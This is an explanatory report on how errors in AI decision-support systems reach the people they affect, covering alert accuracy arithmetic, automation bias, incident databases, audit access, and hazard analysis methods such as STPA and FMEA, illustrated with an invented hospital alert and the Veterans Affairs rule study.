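# Harm pathways in AI-assisted human decisions: how auditors trace errors to the people they affect

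## What is a harm pathway, and why does a system's accuracy not reveal it?

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps by which an error in an AI system, or in its use, leads to injury or loss for a person. Many AI systems are decision support systems, which give a score, alert, label or recommendation to someone such as a nurse, judge or benefits officer, who then decides what to do with it. For an error in the system to cause harm, someone has to read the output, rely on it to make a decision and act on that decision. The error may stop at any of these steps.

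Suppose a nurse works on a ward where software scores every patient's risk. The output is what appears on the screen, such as "high risk of deterioration", and it is the only step that a test of the software measures. The reading is what the nurse takes the output to mean, which might be "call the doctor" or "this thing goes off all night". The decision is what she chooses to do. The action is what then happens, which can differ from the decision. She may choose to call the doctor but reach nobody for forty minutes. The outcome is what becomes of the patient, who may recover without treatment or die despite prompt care.

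### Errors, hazards and near misses

Most of the vocabulary comes from patient safety. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines an error as doing something wrong (commission) or failing to do the right thing (omission) in a way that injured someone or could have. Recommending a dangerous dose is an error of commission, and failing to warn about that dose is an error of omission.

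A separate AHRQ glossary defines a hazard as a setting or technology with the potential to cause harm, and harm as death or a bodily impairment that requires intervention. That definition of harm is too narrow outside a hospital, where a person can lose a visa or an income, so harm here includes loss as well as injury. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes the same distinction for AI in general between incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it could occur. Potential harm is harm that could credibly follow if someone acted on a bad output or left an omission uncorrected.

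A barrier is any check, such as a second reader or a dose limit, that can stop an error before it reaches a person. Safety researchers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

The definition of "near miss" is less settled. In AHRQ's example, a nurse hands one patient's pills to his roommate, who notices that they are not his and refuses them. AHRQ calls this a near miss because an error occurred but detection or luck prevented injury. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* limits the term to events that never reached a patient, so if a patient spots a wrong drug and refuses it, that is an incident. Two hospitals could therefore classify the same event differently. AHRQ's broader definition is better for tracing AI errors because it includes every error that was stopped before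 it caused injury.

### An invented hospital alert

The following example is invented, with round numbers. A hospital alert monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true alerts | 95 false alerts | 135 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 855 correct silences | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert fires (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it does not fire (855 of 950, or 90%). The base rate is the share of all patients who deteriorate (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%).

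So seven alerts in ten are false, although the specificity is 90%. The stable patients outnumber the others nineteen to one, and a tenth of a large group is more people than four fifths of a small one. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

which here gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095). Move the same software to a unit where 1% of patients deteriorate and the value drops to about 7.5%. Where 20% deteriorate, it rises to 67%. Nothing in the software has changed.

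Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The alert is correct for 895 of 1,000 patients, or 89.5%. An alert that never fired would be correct for 950, yet it would miss all 50 patients it should have flagged.

Real alerts often perform less well than the invented one. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) covers 111,346 hospitalisations at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 4.6% of which involved deterioration. For deterioration within the next 12 hours, a widely used commercial score had a sensitivity of 17%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 3.6%. The paper's own model, which combined that score with the text of clinicians' pager messages, had a sensitivity of 25%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 10%. The predictive values are low partly because deterioration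 is rarer within 12 hours than over a whole stay.

Designers also choose the threshold for an alert. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes one model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity, and another with 64% specificity and 90% sensitivity. In the invented hospital, the first setting would produce 19 false alerts and 37 missed cases, and the second 342 false alerts and 5 missed cases. Which setting is safer depends on how nurses respond to the second one's 387 total alerts, and the table has no data on that.

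### From counts to people

Every cell of the table includes some patients who come to harm and some who do not. If a nurse ignores a true alert, the patient is no better off than if the system had missed him, but the table still lists the alert as a success. A false alert may lead only to a glance at a patient who is plainly well, or it may lead to treatment he did not need. Some of the ten missed patients will be fine because somebody noticed them anyway.

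A large study of a sepsis alert shows how patient outcomes can differ even when the alert is correct. According to Medical Xpress (2022), Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals and analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The alert was correct for every patient analysed, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. However, the study was observational, and quick confirmation may have gone to patients whose illness was easier to recognise or treat, so some of the difference may not be due to the clinicians' response.

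Researchers disagree about whether early warning systems improve outcomes overall. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol of a new trial, describes the evidence for conventional warning scores as limited and inconsistent. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* cites a meta-analysis in which AI-based systems reduced mortality, though the pooled studies differed in patients, models and definitions of outcome.

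*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the doctors who had access to it. That gap may narrow. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work that found modest gains, with signs of larger gains among doctors trained to use the model.

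### Automation bias

People also behave differently when a machine is involved, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without enough checking. The standard formal definition, which the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, includes omission errors, when people overlook a problem that the automation failed to detect, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong directive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

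In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured how missing and false alerts affect prescribing errors. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios on a simulated system, each with one medicine that was clearly dangerous for the patient. Some scenarios had no alerts, some had correct alerts, and in the rest the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the system failed to flag them. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% with no alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference.

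The participants were students in a simulation, and experienced prescribers may do better. But if nurses at the invented hospital behaved as the students did, they would notice about five of the ten missed patients without the alert and only about two with it. The alert's 80% sensitivity does not measure this difference.

More accurate software may not solve this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military and public attitudes to AI advice, cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but people may be less likely to catch each one. Testing the software alone cannot show whether total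 harm falls, because that depends on whether the reduction in errors outweighs any increase in the share that people miss.

### Five failures and where they enter

Misclassification means putting a case in the wrong category. It enters the harm pathway at the system's output. The 95 false alerts and 10 misses are all examples.

Misleading guidance also begins in the output, but it causes harm through how someone reads it and what they decide. Suppose the hypothetical alert correctly reports that a patient is getting worse but adds "probably dehydrated, give fluids" when the patient has heart failure. The alert would still be recorded in the table as true, because the patient is getting worse.

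Overconfidence can come from the system or from the nurse using it. A system is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For example, it may assign 95% confidence to alerts that are right 30% of the time. Even if the score is well calibrated, the nurse may trust it more than is warranted.

Silence means that the system produces no output when action was needed, so nobody has anything to read or question. The ten misses are silences as well as misclassifications. Treating them as misclassifications leads an auditor to examine the threshold, while treating them as silences leads the auditor to ask who else would have noticed. Silence also includes failures such as a crashed server or a disconnected monitor, which don't appear in a test of the model.

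Bad escalation occurs mostly between decision and action. Escalation means passing a case to a person or service with more skill, authority or means to act. It can come too late, go to the wrong place, or happen so often that the people receiving the cases stop responding.

Auditors search for such openings in advance through hazard analysis, and can attach a probability to each step.

### How recorded incidents arise

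The broadest source of evidence across sectors is *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. Its central concept is the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the harmful outcome. Hoffmann requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

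She found six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional and matter most for assisted decisions. AI failures are errors, malfunctions and bias. Failures of human oversight are breakdowns in the human-machine team. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. AI failures were the most common mechanism, involved in 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents, though one incident can involve several mechanisms.

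In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Beneficiaries complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Human review failed as a barrier in Britain, where the company that ran an English test for immigrants used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, a figure that should have discredited it. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet the reviewers declared more than half of the tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann attributes this to automation bias and anchoring, the habit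 of staying close to the first estimate one sees. She also describes reviewers who have good reason not to overrule a machine, such as US doctors who follow an opioid risk score even when a patient in pain needs the drug, because they fear for their licences.

Chicago's acoustic gunfire detector caused integration harm. It led to about 70 police dispatches a day, double the earlier number, and officers then took longer to reach emergency callers. The people who waited had no connection with any of the alerts. In a hospital, a patient could similarly deteriorate while the nurse is checking one of the 95 false alerts, whether or not he had an alert of his own. A table of true and false alerts cannot show that an alert about someone else harmed him.

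The database depends on journalism, so 89 in 200 is a share of what reporters covered, not a rate of harm. Hoffmann acknowledges this and suspects that integration harm is underrepresented. Press reports are also a poor basis for her claim that harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, though her cases do show that simple, single-purpose systems can do serious damage.

### Who audits, and what each can see

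Developers audit their own systems, deploying organisations audit what they buy, and outside auditors and regulators examine both. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) sorts audits by who performs them: the development team (first party), another team in the organisation or a customer with internal information (second party), or an independent auditor (third party). Insiders can ask for anything they need but may have an interest in not finding weaknesses, while outsiders are independent but often see little of the system.

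How much an auditor can learn about a harm pathway depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sees only the outputs for given inputs, from white-box access to a system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data, deployment details and internal evaluations. For tracing harm pathways, outside-the-box material is probably more useful than the model's inner workings, which don't record how a person, such as a nurse, acted on the output. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that even black-box audits have produced insights when auditors also studied the social setting.

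The hospital using the software is best placed to see the reading, the decision and the action, but it may not know that the software played a part. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, report that many US health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate the risks, that staff don't always know which tools contain AI, and that software updates can change the risks. Patients and families have traditionally detected harm early, but these tools are largely invisible to them.

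Regulators rely on others to report problems with devices. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 US reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. Joyce and colleagues note that near misses often occur more frequently than injuries, so the low count of near misses more likely reflects what people report than what happens. Such reports also cannot be turned into a rate. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which uses the US device database, explains that the database's records do not include how many devices are in use and cannot establish cause.

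Legal authority is also divided. In the United States, several federal agencies share oversight of clinical AI, and many administrative tools fall outside their authority. In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be provided to deployers in a form that lets human overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Deployers control much of that context.

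*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete view. Duke Health, where a co-author of *AI Safety in Health Systems* works, has tried to combine the partial views. Its ordinary safety reports now include a flag for AI involvement. A clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people accountable for the tool investigate flagged events together, and they record the potential for harm even where none occurred.

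## How do auditors trace an error from everyday use to a decision?

To trace an error, auditors begin with fieldwork to learn what staff actually do with an alert. They watch people use the system, interview them, read the logs and record where practice departs from the written procedure. They then use hazard analysis to work out which of those departures could hurt somebody, and why.

### Fieldwork

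Suppose the invented hospital's procedure tells the nurse to open each alert, examine the patient within 15 minutes and call the doctor if the patient looks worse. Auditors who sit on the ward for a few shifts, including nights, might find three problems in how staff use the software, even though the software itself works correctly. One nurse copies the risk scores into her handover note, and the next shift reads six-hour-old numbers as if they were current. A dashboard at the nurses' station shows every patient's score, but nobody has the job of reading it. Several nurses click "patient assessed" and do the assessment later, because that is the fastest way to clear an alert.

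Interviews help auditors understand why people do these things. Asking about a particular event ("what did you do after the last alert?") usually works better than asking about habits, which tends to get the official answer. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, drew many of their findings about hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs from interviews with experts. They report that clinicians there often have to sign off on an impossible task before they can reach the next screen. A log would record each of those clicks as an acceptance.

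Logs cover far more shifts than an observer can, but they are easy to misread. Thomas and colleagues report that clinicians in the department override about 90% of alerts. That figure overstates how often clinicians disregard alerts, because it includes purely informational alerts whose only button is "OK", and pressing that button counts as an override. The detailed logs also disappear after 30 days, so an auditor who arrives in June cannot use them to find out what a rule did in March.

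Observation can also correct a wrong diagnosis. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to change the software. An auditor who saw only the maintenance records would have suspected weak pedals or careless pilots.

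During fieldwork, people may follow the rules more closely while an auditor is watching, and the auditor could spend a week on a ward without seeing a patient deteriorate. Auditors therefore also need a way to find dangerous sequences of events that they have not observed.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Leveson and Thomas of MIT set it out in a handbook. Their premise is that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one of their examples, car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill although neither the ferries nor the cars aboard had malfunctioned. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and service could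 not resume until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA has four steps. Auditors begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, where a loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the invented hospital, the list might include a patient's death or injury and the exhaustion of the nurses. Auditors then identify the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition is narrower than the patient-safety one, under which a technology can itself be a hazard. Two hazards for the hospital would be:

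- H-1: A deteriorating patient goes without timely treatment.
- H-2: A patient receives treatment that he does not need.

"The alert misses a patient" is one possible cause of H-1, so it is not on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name components at this stage, because naming them makes analysts overlook other causes. A patient can also go untreated because the nurse is busy or the doctor is asleep. Analysts invert a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "a deteriorating patient must receive treatment within a set time".

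In the second step, auditors draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Each controller, which may be a person, a team or a piece of software, sends control actions down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. A controller also has a process model, its picture of the current situation. A nurse's process model is what she believes about the patient. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong, often because feedback was late, misleading or absent.

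In the invented hospital, a rules team sets the alert's thresholds and decides which data it uses. The software sends alerts to the nurse, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. Feedback should travel the other way. The nurse enters her observations of the patient in the record, which the software reads, and the rules team receives complaints and usage logs. Drawing the diagram may reveal a gap. If nobody tells the rules team which patients deteriorated without an alert, the team cannot learn that a threshold is too high.

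It is not always obvious whether an alert is a control action or feedback. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) raises this question in applying STPA to a Dutch early-warning system for sepsis in preterm infants. If doctors may ignore the warning, it is feedback that informs their decision. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software partly controls the doctors. An auditor should find out which is true in practice, because an officially optional warning may be hard to ignore if managers question everyone who does so. Leveson and Thomas note that analysts who mistake one for the other will usually find the same problems at a later step, so the label matters less for the rest of the analysis.

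The diagram shows only that a channel exists. It does not assume that people obey instructions or that messages arrive.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, auditors take each control action in the diagram and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

1. Nobody gives the action when the situation requires it.
2. Someone or something gives the action when doing so is dangerous, or gives it in the wrong amount or direction.
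3. The action comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last item applies only to actions that have a duration, such as braking or giving a drug through a drip.

A complete entry names the controller, the action, the way in which it is unsafe, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances are essential because they can determine whether an action is hazardous. *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, gives the example of a doctor prescribing a medicine, which is hazardous if the patient is allergic to it. Similarly, an auditor cannot use the entry "the software sends an alert" unless it also gives the circumstances, as in "the software sends an alert when the patient is stable".

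The table applies the four questions to the invented hospital.

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends an alert | No alert when a patient is deteriorating | Alert when the patient is stable | Alert hours after the patient's blood pressure began to fall | Alert disappears before the nurse has read it |
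| Nurse calls the doctor | No call when a patient is deteriorating | Call about a stable patient when a sicker one needs the doctor | Call only after an hour of trying other remedies | Not applicable, because a call is a single act |
| Rules team updates the alert | No update when the laboratory changes the code for a blood test that the alert uses | Update with a threshold that does not suit the ward | Update weeks after the code has changed | Work stops when only some wards have the new version |

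The "not given" column makes auditors look for missing alerts. The alert log lists the 135 alerts that fired but not the ten patients the software missed, so an auditor could check every entry without coming across any of those patients. With STPA, auditors start from the action and ask when its absence would be dangerous. They therefore enter "no alert when a patient is deteriorating" in the table before anyone knows whether it has ever happened. They can then search the medical records for patients who deteriorated and check whether an alert came first.

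The same column applies to people and teams. The team that maintains the software can take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, as the students did in the prescribing simulation. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, points out that when an alert does not fire, the team may assume that the rule behind it is working.

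Auditors fill in the table even where a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry for a missed alert even though a hospital might object that the alert is harmless because nurses check every patient every four hours. Those checks may fail or prove inadequate. Keeping such entries makes the analysis more thorough, but the table doesn't show which entries are likely.

### Loss scenarios

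The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen and how a correct action could fail to take effect. Kim sorts them into four classes by whether the problem lies in the controller's decision, the feedback it receives, the path that carries its instruction, or the person or process being controlled.

Suppose a patient in the invented hospital deteriorates and no doctor treats him. The nurse may have had the information she needed but decided not to call because the last seven alerts were false. She may have had no information because the alert appeared only on the dashboard that nobody reads. She may have called, but the paging system sent her message to a doctor who had gone home. Or the right doctor may have received the message but stayed with another emergency. The outcome for the patient is the same in each case, but the remedies differ.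 Retraining the nurse might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't fix the paging system.

Explaining an error at one level often leads auditors to ask about the level above. If the nurse had no alert, they ask why the software did not send one, and the cause may be in the rules team's work. Kim describes such a case, in which a hospital has a rule that warns clinicians when a patient on a certain drug is due for a laboratory test. The record system's internal code for the drug changes, but the team does not update the rule, so the warning may not fire when it should.

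A network fault might have kept the news from the team, but Kim also lists causes that involve no breakdown. The team may believe that the rule covers every version of the drug when it matches only the brand name. Team members may think that another group has made the change, or they may be waiting for a slow approval or following an order to freeze all updates. By tracing these causes back, auditors can connect a nurse's decision at three in the morning with a change to a drug database months earlier.

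### The Veterans Affairs study

Thomas and colleagues carried out such an analysis on the Department of Veterans Affairs' clinical decision support within one commercial record system, Oracle Cerner Millennium. The department runs the largest integrated health system in the United States, with 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones, according to Leveson and colleagues. To finish within the contract period, Thomas and colleagues concentrated on the clinicians, the software, the health IT team that writes and maintains the rules, and the councils of specialists that request new rules. They describe their lists of unsafe actions and scenarios as incomplete.

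The software applies rules that people have written, not a model trained on data. A trained model would add problems, such as reasoning that staff cannot inspect. But most of the study's findings concern how people maintain alerts and respond to them, so those findings probably apply to AI alerts as well.

Several of the unsafe actions are failures to act. The software does not generate an alert when the server is overloaded, because it may skip a check without sending a notice. The IT team does not fix a broken rule, because nobody has reported it. A council does not request a rule change when clinical guidelines change, because its members do not track which rules depend on them.

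Another unsafe action begins in routine note-taking, when a patient mentions a drug that a different doctor prescribed and the clinician types it into the notes as free text. She may assume that the software searches the notes, but its interaction rules may use only the formal medication list. A colleague could later prescribe a drug that interacts dangerously with the first one, see no warning, and have no reason to suspect a problem.

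Thomas and colleagues then looked for conditions that lay behind many scenarios at once, which they call systemic factors. They found seven:

- feedback that is missing, late or unused
- reacting to problems instead of looking for them
- too few staff and too little computing power
- inadequate oversight
- competing priorities
- rules that nobody owns
- a failure to learn from past events

The lack of ownership may be the most important problem. The department has about 4,000 rules, and three or four people manage them. Many groups assume that the IT team owns the rules, but that team is not responsible for evaluating how well they perform. A few specialties, such as pharmacy, have experienced users who informally look after their own rules. In the other specialties, nobody checks whether a rule still matches current guidelines or how often its alerts are false.

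This helps explain why so much feedback goes unused. The department has data on how often rules fire and how often clinicians override them, but no group is assigned to study those data. About a third of the rules come from the vendor, and the department is several versions behind on some of them because the vendor does not reliably announce updates. Staff carefully document the reason for each rule when they approve it, but nothing links that document to the live rule. When investigators examine an injury or a death, the IT team does not receive their findings, even when a rule directly caused the harm.

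One example of these competing priorities is a rule that automatically updates a patient's "dosing weight", the weight clinicians use to calculate doses, whenever someone records a new measurement. The rule is useful on hospital wards, where staff often forget to enter the figure, but cancer specialists need a fixed weight for a course of chemotherapy. When a patient is weighed at a routine appointment, the rule changes the figure and makes the treatment plan inaccurate. The specialists then have to review the plan by hand, even though an auditor who tested the rule would find that it works as intended.

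The study describes in detail what could go wrong and why, but it does not measure how often patients are harmed. Many of the scenarios came from interviews, so they reflect what the experts knew and were willing to discuss. There is better evidence that malfunctions are common. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced at least one decision support malfunction in the previous year.

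### Mapping failures onto each exchange

STPA covers whole organisations, and its questions are the same for an AI system as for a valve. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a narrower method for analysing exchanges between a person and an AI system. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project, when changes are cheaper.

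Auditors treat the person and the machine as two decision-makers that each repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act, often at different speeds. They draw both cycles side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they go through a general list of failure modes, adapt the relevant ones to the system, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

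Some of the questions on the list concern the machine's output. Analysts ask how often the output is acceptable, whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same result. They also ask whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, how the system handles and reports uncertainty, and how well it works in conditions at the edge of what its designers planned for. In the invented hospital, a score that jumps between "low" and "high" whenever a patient's pulse changes by one beat would be unstable, even if it were right on average.

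Analysts also ask what the person intends to do with the output. The person might use it in a way the designers did not intend (misuse), exploit it deliberately (abuse) or ignore it (disuse).

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system, inspired by a real incident in December 2023. In that incident, an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it sooner. In the invented version, an AI system recommends where to insert an unplanned arrival in the landing sequence. The controller sees the recommendation, compares it with her own plan and chooses between them.

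At this point, the controller may fail to understand the recommendation in time. Auditors can trace this failure forward to two opposite results. She may stop reading recommendations after several she can't understand, which is disuse, or she may accept one without understanding it, which is misuse. Auditors can also trace the failure back to two possible causes. The system may be handling unusual data badly, or it may keep changing the sequence in response to small changes in its input. Larwood and colleagues suggest a notification when conditions approach the edge of the system's intended range, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how controllers accept its recommendations.

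The example shows why an auditor should not assume that a bad recommendation has a single effect on the person who receives it. However, it only illustrates the method and does not test it. The paper gives no fixed procedure for tracing a failure, on the grounds that this depends on the system. The example also covers only the exchange between controller and machine, so it would not reveal a problem like the Veterans Affairs rules that nobody owns. The list is probably most useful inside an STPA, where it can help auditors think of ways an AI system's output could mislead someone.

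### What STPA adds to checking each component

The usual alternative is to examine components one at a time. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, analysts ask what would happen if each part failed. Harrington (2025), in the MIT master's thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, describes this as excellent for finding single parts whose failure would bring down a system. It is less suited to cases where nothing fails, such as the dosing-weight rule.

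Harrington discusses a death at a Tennessee hospital in 2017. A nurse meant to give a patient a sedative, Versed, before a scan, but instead took vecuronium, which causes paralysis, from the drug cabinet. The cabinet had undergone hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had given the same scrutiny to the conditions in which she was using the cabinet. Her unit was short of staff, she was handling several urgent tasks, and she was working in an area she did not know well.

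The sepsis system for preterm infants is meant to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. Rismani and colleagues pointed out that the team preparing the data might choose variables that already contain information about the doctors' suspicions. A model trained on those variables could do well in a test, because a doctor's suspicion is a good predictor of sepsis. On the ward, it might warn doctors only about infants they were already worried about. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy could miss this, because the problem lies in the relationship between the data, the model and its purpose.

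It is harder to establish how much more STPA finds in general. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, claim that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods did, and many others, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Case studies such as the Veterans Affairs one show that STPA finds plausible problems that staff recognise, but not how many of those problems another method would have missed or whether fewer patients were harmed afterwards.

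Leveson and Thomas also reject models that treat an accident as a chain of failures, including the Swiss cheese model, because they argue that a chain leaves out feedback and the indirect influence of managers, vendors and regulators. This criticism applies to harm pathways, which are also chains, and gives auditors good reason to look beyond them. Pathways are still useful because a sequence from output to outcome is the clearest way to record what happened to one patient, and auditors need such records to count how often an error gets through. The control structure is better for explaining why the same error keeps getting through.

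### Cost and dependence on the analysts

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and reliant on experts, which makes it a poor fit for teams that release software quickly. Most software teams do no hazard analysis at all, so STPA may be a lot of extra work for them even if, as claimed, it costs less than older methods.

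Leveson and colleagues argue that preventing injuries is far cheaper than dealing with each one afterwards. Their claim that almost every industry except health care uses formal hazard analysis is too sweeping. Harrington notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and the organisation that oversees hospital certification both recommend failure modes and effects analysis for medical devices. But most other American health software faces no explicit requirement for such analysis.

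The results also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete. Even if that is true, it guarantees only that analysts will consider all four types. They still have to think of the circumstances that would make an action dangerous, and someone who has never worked a night shift may not think of the paging system.

Harrington argues that analysts without training in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and with each other at work, may miss critical interactions. She cites evidence that engineers can't spot such problems just because they are human themselves, though they often believe they can. Her thesis provides templates to prompt analysts with less training. Lack of access to the workplace can limit an analysis just as much. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on a published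 paper and a preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist. Those sources can reveal problems in the design, but not whether a particular ward has started to ignore the alerts.

### Using language models for hazard analysis

Hong and colleagues propose that language models take over part of the work, with people supervising the important steps. They tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform. They analysed 20 groups of people with an interest in the app and 145 possible losses. From these losses they derived 1,159 hazards, which the model helped merge into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

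Some of the results were useful. The researchers say that without such a systematic analysis they would not have thought of certain hazards, like the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The process also exposed a weakness in their design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the app, but had not arranged for anyone to check it regularly or considered that frequent notifications might lead people to stop looking.

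The list of 50 hazards is less useful than its length suggests. The STPA handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at the level of the whole system, and warns analysts against naming components in them. One of the 50 is that the app lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a hazard. Analysts would have to do a lot of sorting to separate dangers from missing features, and Hong and colleagues accept that developers must still judge what is relevant and important.

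One example also cannot show whether an experienced analyst would have produced a better list. Newer models would probably do the task better than GPT-4o, but any model can work only from the information it receives. If the description of the invented hospital covers only the written procedure, a model may suggest that nurses could clear alerts before assessing patients, but the auditors would still have to visit the ward to find out whether nurses do this.

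## How do auditors rank failures and put numbers on a path?

A hazard analysis of the invented hospital could list a hundred ways for a patient to come to harm, more than the hospital can fix at once. Auditors can score each failure and start with the highest-scoring ones. Where they have data, they can also estimate how often an error gets past each step between the software and the patient, and use this to calculate how much a particular repair would help.

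### Failure modes and effects analysis

The usual scoring method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the component-by-component alternative to STPA. Analysts list the possible failures and their effects, then give each failure three scores, often from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. The detection score is higher the more likely the failure is to go unnoticed until it has done its damage. Analysts multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

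Here are two invented rows for the hospital alert:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes a test code, no alert fires, and a patient dies | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| A false alert sends a nurse to a patient who is well | 2 | 10 | 7 | 140 |

The false alert scores 7 for detection because the nurse usually can't tell that it is false until she reaches the bed. Multiplying the scores lets a high score in one column make up for a low score in another, so the hospital would deal with this nuisance before the failure that kills someone.

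The scores are also only ranks, so the ratios between them have no meaning. A death is far more than five times as bad as a wasted walk, and a daily event is far more than ten times as common as one that happens once in ten years. The product of three ranks therefore has no unit, and an 80 in one hospital can't be compared with an 80 in another.

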